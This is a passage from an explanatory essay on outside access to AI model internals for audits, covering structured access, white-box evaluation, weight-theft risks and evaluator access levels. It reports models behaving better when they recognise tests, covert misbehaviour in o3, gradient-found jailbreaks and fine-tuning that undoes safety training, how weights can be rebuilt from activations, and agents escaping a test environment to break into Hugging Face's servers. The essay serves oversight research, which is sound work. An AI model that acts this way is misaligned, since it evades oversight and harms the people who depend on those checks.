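Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition used new questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored poorly. But scores also fell among companies that were in both of the last two editions, with Meta going from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release.

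Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below the average in 2025, although they publish their models' weights. A researcher can examine every activation in one of these models and still not know what text it was trained on. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value such documentation more than ordinary chatbot users do.

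The index mostly measures documents, so a high score does not mean that anyone understands what a model has learned. The best voluntary source on what a model has learned is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. SB 53 accepts a system card as the required report if it contains the required information. A company could meet these modest requirements without mentioning interpretability.

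Anthropic goes well beyond the legal requirements. Its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described experiments on the representations that the model used to recognise artificial tests. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on recognising the test, which benchmark scores would not reveal. But Anthropic chose which experiments to run and report.

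OpenAI has relied more on chains of thought. Its GPT-5 system card, also from 2025, reported that a monitor found signs of deception in about 2.1 percent of the reasoning model's responses in a sample of realistic conversations, down from 4.8 percent for the earlier o3. This evidence concerns the text the model writes, not its activations, and customers cannot check it because OpenAI hides the raw reasoning. Google's account of the training accident with Gemini's reasoning was also useful to outsiders, but none of these laws clearly required Google to publish it.

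## Can internals be inspected without being given away?

Structured access is a compromise between publishing a model's weights and publishing only documents about it. The model stays on machines that its owner controls or trusts, and outsiders run experiments on it there, under rules about what they may do and what results they may take away.

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, defined structured access in 2022 as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". A paid chat service could fit that description, so the term means little until somebody specifies what outsiders may do. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access researchers need. They divided it into five kinds: getting text from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, changing its internals, and knowing how its developer made it. They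 counted how often published safety papers had used each kind and interviewed twelve researchers.

Researchers who tested what models can do mostly managed with text alone, but those who studied how models work needed to read and change both weights and activations. Some had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of what *x* and *y* stand for after a user defines them, which GPT-4 did easily and the open models of the time did badly. This is less of a problem now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But outsiders may still not know how a model was trained. One writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publishing that the model had received no such training.

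In an early plan for structured access, Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research interface with stable model versions, output probabilities, fine-tuning and families of related models. They left out any way to read or change the models' internals (weights and activations) because they considered these too sensitive and the methods for using them too immature.

Two interviewees disagreed about whether a model's internals could be safely opened to inspection. One thought researchers could map where a model does something without seeing its underlying numbers. For example, an activation patching experiment can return only one score per layer. The other replied that any such arrangement would reveal a good deal about the model's design. Both were right, since one score per layer also reveals how many layers there are. But nobody can run a model, or recover what it knows,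 from its number of layers.

### The case for white-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for letting auditors do more than send prompts. Prompting can reveal a failure but cannot rule out others, because nobody can try every prompt. The choice of prompts also biases the result, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the fault.

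White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. Gradients show how a small change to an input would move the model towards or away from a given answer, so the auditor can use them to find a prompt that breaks the safeguards. Such prompts often look like gibberish, and a person would be unlikely to find them by guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on open models, then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

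Fine-tuning is another way to find hidden abilities. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can do the same learns what a thief, or a customer with fine-tuning access, could get out of the model.

Casper and colleagues also hoped to rule out some faults by inspecting a model's internals. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its user's politics. If a probe cannot predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably cannot adjust its answers to the user's politics. A failed probe is good evidence against pandering, provided the probe was strong enough to find the information. The auditor learns much less from a successful probe, because a model can hold information without using it.

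The arguments from attacks and fine-tuning are stronger than the argument from interpretability, and neither requires anyone to understand what the internals mean. The argument from interpretability depends on tools that Casper and colleagues conceded were imperfect. These tools have had mixed results since then, and some did not help Karvonen and colleagues' predictors.

In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for source code than for weights, which hold what a model has learned.

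They also asked for access to the training data, methods and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box access. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can run different ones. They warned that a weak audit can do harm by persuading regulators and the public to trust a model for bad reasons.

They propose three ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Companies could let auditors run any white-box procedure remotely without copying the weights. In one version of this, auditors write their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the finished tests are then run on the real ones. Companies could also bring auditors on site to work in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its 300 or so inspectors to nuclear facilities. Finally, companies could bind auditors by contract, as they do with accountants.

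### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

The most developed system for remote work on internals is the National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF, which the US National Science Foundation funds. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free software library. As Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe it, an experiment goes through four steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer, in much the same code that people use to build neural networks. For the monuments example, the code copies the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 into the Colosseum prompt.
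2. NNsight does not run the code straight away. It turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations showing which result feeds into which, and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF inserts these operations among the model's own. The model computes its first 20 layers as usual, the graph replaces one activation, and the model carries on from there.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving, in this case perhaps the final scores for "Paris" and "Rome".

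The researcher receives two numbers, and the weights stay on the server. The researcher can also use the graph to calculate gradients or change several activations at once, and so can do most of what someone with a copy of the model could do.

NDIF keeps its models loaded for many people to share, and a task there may run for a fraction of a second. On a rented cluster, a researcher has to load the model first, and larger models take longer to load. Bau said models become impractical for most academics at about 100 billion weights, because larger ones need several linked machines and engineers to run them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most research on internals used models far weaker than the best open ones.

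NDIF serves only open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama 3.1 405B as an example, which the service splits across several processors. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free, runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and is open to researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who do not write code can use Workbench, which, like PatchLens, runs experiments from a browser.

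Nobody can use NDIF to examine Claude, Gemini or GPT-6. In his 2024 memo, Bau only "envisions" adding providers that would host closed models with protection against theft. Bau and colleagues proposed to the US government that this arrangement become a national standard, under which companies would keep the weights and the training secret but let outsiders inspect the calculations. They compare it to the web, where a site's server code stays private but anyone can inspect the code it sends to a browser. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because websites have to send that code for the page to work, whereas an AI company can sell answers without revealing any activations.

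### Would a download limit stop theft?

Bau's main technical safeguard is a limit on how much data each user can take out of the service. Most experiments return very little data, so a provider could set the limit low enough that copying a large model would take "many months or years" even if all users pooled their allowances, and a watchful provider would notice. Bau and colleagues later wrote in one place that the standard precludes copying, and in another that it can minimise the risk.

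Whether the limit works depends on how the provider sets it. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes:

| Limit | Most that thieves could download in a day | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day for all users together | 10 gigabytes | 200 days |
| The same, with weights compressed to half a byte | 10 gigabytes | 50 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day per user, 1,000 users colluding | 1 terabyte | 2 days |
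| 1 gigabyte a day per user, 24,000 accounts | 24 terabytes | 2 hours |

A shared limit protects the model well. Thieves who used all of it would leave nothing for other users, whose complaints would expose the theft. If they used only a tenth of the limit to avoid notice, copying the uncompressed model would take five and a half years, and by then the model would be obsolete.

A download limit for each user protects a model's internals poorly, because each thief can download a different piece. Anthropic's complaint about distillation includes a figure of 24,000 false accounts. NDIF checks people's affiliations, which would make it hard to create that many, but a commercial service open to any customer would have more trouble preventing them.

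The shared limit also severely restricts researchers. In Llama 3.1 405B, one activation is a list of 16,384 numbers and the model has 126 layers, so saving the activations from every layer for one token takes about 4 megabytes. If 1,000 people shared 10 gigabytes a day equally, each could save the full activations for two tokens a day. A patching experiment would fit easily within that limit, since it returns only scores. But researchers would have to train a sparse autoencoder inside the service and export only the result, because activations from one layer for a billion tokens would fill about 33 terabytes, more than the model itself.

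#### Rebuilding weights from activations

A provider cannot protect the weights just by refusing requests for them. Suppose that one step of a model multiplies two numbers by a small table of weights:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | 1 |
| Second row | 2 | 5 |

A user who can change activations can work out the weights one column at a time. If the user sets the input to 1 and 0, the output is 3 and 2, which is the first column of the weight table. An input of 0 and 1 gives the second column, 1 and 5. The same method works on real tables, which have thousands of columns. Bucknall and Trager write that someone with comprehensive access to activations could infer the weights approximately "without significant difficulty". Casper and colleagues say that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent copying, since a small subset of the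 weights would reveal little and the wrong set of activations might reveal a lot.

The download limit still helps here, because stealing the whole table column by column takes at least as much downloading as copying the weights directly. But a provider that relied on blocking certain requests, without limiting the total downloaded, would be seriously exposed to this kind of theft.

Structured access also lets outside users run code alongside the weights, which gives attackers more ways to break in. A download limit on the official interface doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights through a flaw in the server.

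#### Why the limit does not prevent distillation

Distillers use a model's outputs rather than its weights, and the outputs take up much less space. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges between MiniMax and Claude. At about 700 words, or 4 kilobytes, each, they would take up about 52 gigabytes, around a fortieth of the size of the trillion-weight model. The shared limit of 10 gigabytes a day would delay a distiller by less than a week. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take up 0.6 gigabytes, less than one user's daily allowance under the looser rule.

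No limit can stop distillation without also stopping ordinary customers, who receive the same kind of text. Deeper access could make distillation easier, because a student model learns more from output probabilities and raw reasoning than from finished answers. A provider that offered this access would have to rely on checking who its users are, watching for suspicious patterns of requests and enforcing contracts. Closed companies already use these defences, and the gaps would be the same.

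### What outside evaluators get

Companies already let a few outsiders test closed models before release. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete, among other things, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also run tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels to describe what such evaluators receive:

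| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Query the model before release, including versions without safety training, and read its raw chain of thought | Topics left out of the training data, the standing instructions, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2, grey-box | Also see output probabilities, fine-tune the model, and see how its safety filters respond | Also how the internal tests worked | At least 20 business days |
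| 3, white-box | Also read and change activations, and use gradients | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

In practice, evaluators often get less than the first level. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results, which was better than no statement, but METR could not check it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

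Companies have sometimes given more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how they worked. Companies have also offered fine-tuning and output probabilities at various times, so Charnock and colleagues think they could readily provide the second level of access. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and that outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work.

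#### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act, leaves much unspecified about the access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues say "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these to their three levels, but admit that others could read the Code differently. The Code's figure for most evaluations is twenty business days.

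Apollo Research applies the Code's phrase "adequate access" to a company's in-house evaluators. That access covers the chain of thought, activations, gradients and output scores "as appropriate". For independent evaluators, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) quotes a different phrase from the Code, "sufficient access, information, time and resources", which includes internal components where appropriate. A company could therefore give its own staff the activations, decide that outsiders do not need them, and argue that it has complied.

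Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), calls for closing that gap. It argues that outside evaluators should have access to at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and model versions with fewer safeguards. It also calls for parity, meaning that outsiders should get an equivalent of any access that a company's own evaluators have used, unless the company can show that outsiders do not need it.

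Their main reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. In a project that Apollo ran with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and when they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Nobody could run that experiment with an ordinary account, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

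Outside evaluators also need more than the chain of thought. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested 0.8 percent of the time, but tools that read its activations indicated unspoken awareness 6.5 percent of the time. An evaluator limited to text would have seen only the first figure. The second figure is imprecise because the tools can produce false details, which is a reason to let other people try their own tools on the same activations.

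Apollo Research would gain from the access it asks for, since its work is testing models before release. Parity is still a sensible rule, because it ties outsiders' access to what the company found necessary. But a company could avoid the duty by running no white-box tests, which would leave everyone knowing less.

#### Sharing access securely

Hurel and colleagues consider access from the company's side. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after workshops and interviews involving 39 experts in total, with three workshops held. Google supported the project. They list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They match each kind of access to these risks and suggest who should guard against them.

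Most of the safeguards are familiar from computer security. Evaluators should see only what their test requires, for a fixed time, on a system designed assuming that somebody will break in. Hurel and colleagues also separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them, which is useful because an evaluator who only runs probes does not need to change them.

They do not say how much access is sufficient, and the field is still far from a shared vocabulary for describing access. They adopt Charnock and colleagues' three levels but move the raw chain of thought from the first level to the second. They also allow some activations at the second level, which Charnock and colleagues' summary of that level does not mention. If a company announced that it had given evaluators "level 2 access", a reader would not know whether the evaluators had seen any activations.

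Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs may later offer more technical protection. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into, so an evaluator could run a test on a company's model there without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think both need to become more efficient and less troublesome before companies can rely on them for models of this size.

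Many of the people behind these proposals have worked together. Bucknall, Bau and three people from Apollo Research co-authored Casper and colleagues' paper, and Casper co-authored Charnock and colleagues'. Their agreement that evaluators need deeper access therefore counts for less than agreement between separate groups would, but the o3 experiment is evidence regardless of who makes the proposals.

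### The OpenAI dismissals

Rules about access usually cover what a company's servers will return. But evaluators also learn from talking to staff, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how unclear the rules for those conversations can be.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

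According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say what information was involved.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had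 discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR and he may still have told METR something that a policy did not allow. Outsiders cannot judge, because neither the policy nor the messages are public. The disagreement is about who decides what evaluators may be told. A company cannot be sure of keeping its secrets if each employee decides, but if the company decides case by case and can punish people afterwards, cautious employees will tell evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluators will not know what they have missed.

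California's protection for staff who report serious dangers to the authorities may not cover this, since METR is a private organisation. Before an investigation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing which topics named staff may discuss freely and who can rule quickly on anything else.

#### Evaluators inside laboratories

The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep a promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation, not yet enacted, that would put evaluators inside the leading laboratories and require risk assessments and outside testing.

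Evaluators on site could use a model's internals without any download limit, because nothing would have to leave the building. They could also ask the model's engineers what an odd result means. If a law required the company to admit them, it could not respond to an unwelcome report by declining to invite them back, as it can under a voluntary arrangement.

They would still depend on the company for passwords, computing time and explanations, and after a year of working alongside its staff they might find it harder to write that its model is unsafe. A law would have to specify who pays them, who can remove them, what they may publish and what staff may tell them. Without that last rule, the trouble at OpenAI could easily happen again.

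### What would the public gain?

Even if only vetted evaluators can see a model's internals, the public still gets a second opinion on the developer's findings. For example, an outside team with access to Claude's activations could repeat Anthropic's experiment on desperation and publish whether it got the same result.

Confidentiality would limit what the team could write. Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who receive sensitive information may be unable to publish results that depend on it. Some details should stay private in any case, such as a working method for getting past a filter against biological weapons. But a confidentiality agreement could also cover an embarrassing result, and readers could not tell whether something had been left out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

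Financial auditing shows that people can rely on a confidential inspection. Accountants examine a company's private records and publish a short opinion, which investors use without seeing the records. Casper and colleagues describe what supports this in the United States, including common standards, rules against conflicts of interest and agencies that enforce them. Voluntary testing of AI models has no comparable system and no agreed methods. Accountants can also check whether figures add up with far more confidence than anyone can check whether a model is planning to deceive.

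Vetted access satisfies the other arguments for openness less well, because a sceptical scientist or a student with a new idea would also need vetting. A service like NDIF could admit thousands of people instead of a few dozen, if companies were willing to put their closed models on it.

Auditors can publish the conditions of their work without revealing anything about a model's internals. Casper and colleagues ask for audits to state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A useful report would also include how many days they had, who paid them, whether the company could change the text, and what kinds of material it removed. Readers could then tell a week of sending prompts from a month of experiments on activations, even if neither team found any sign of deception.
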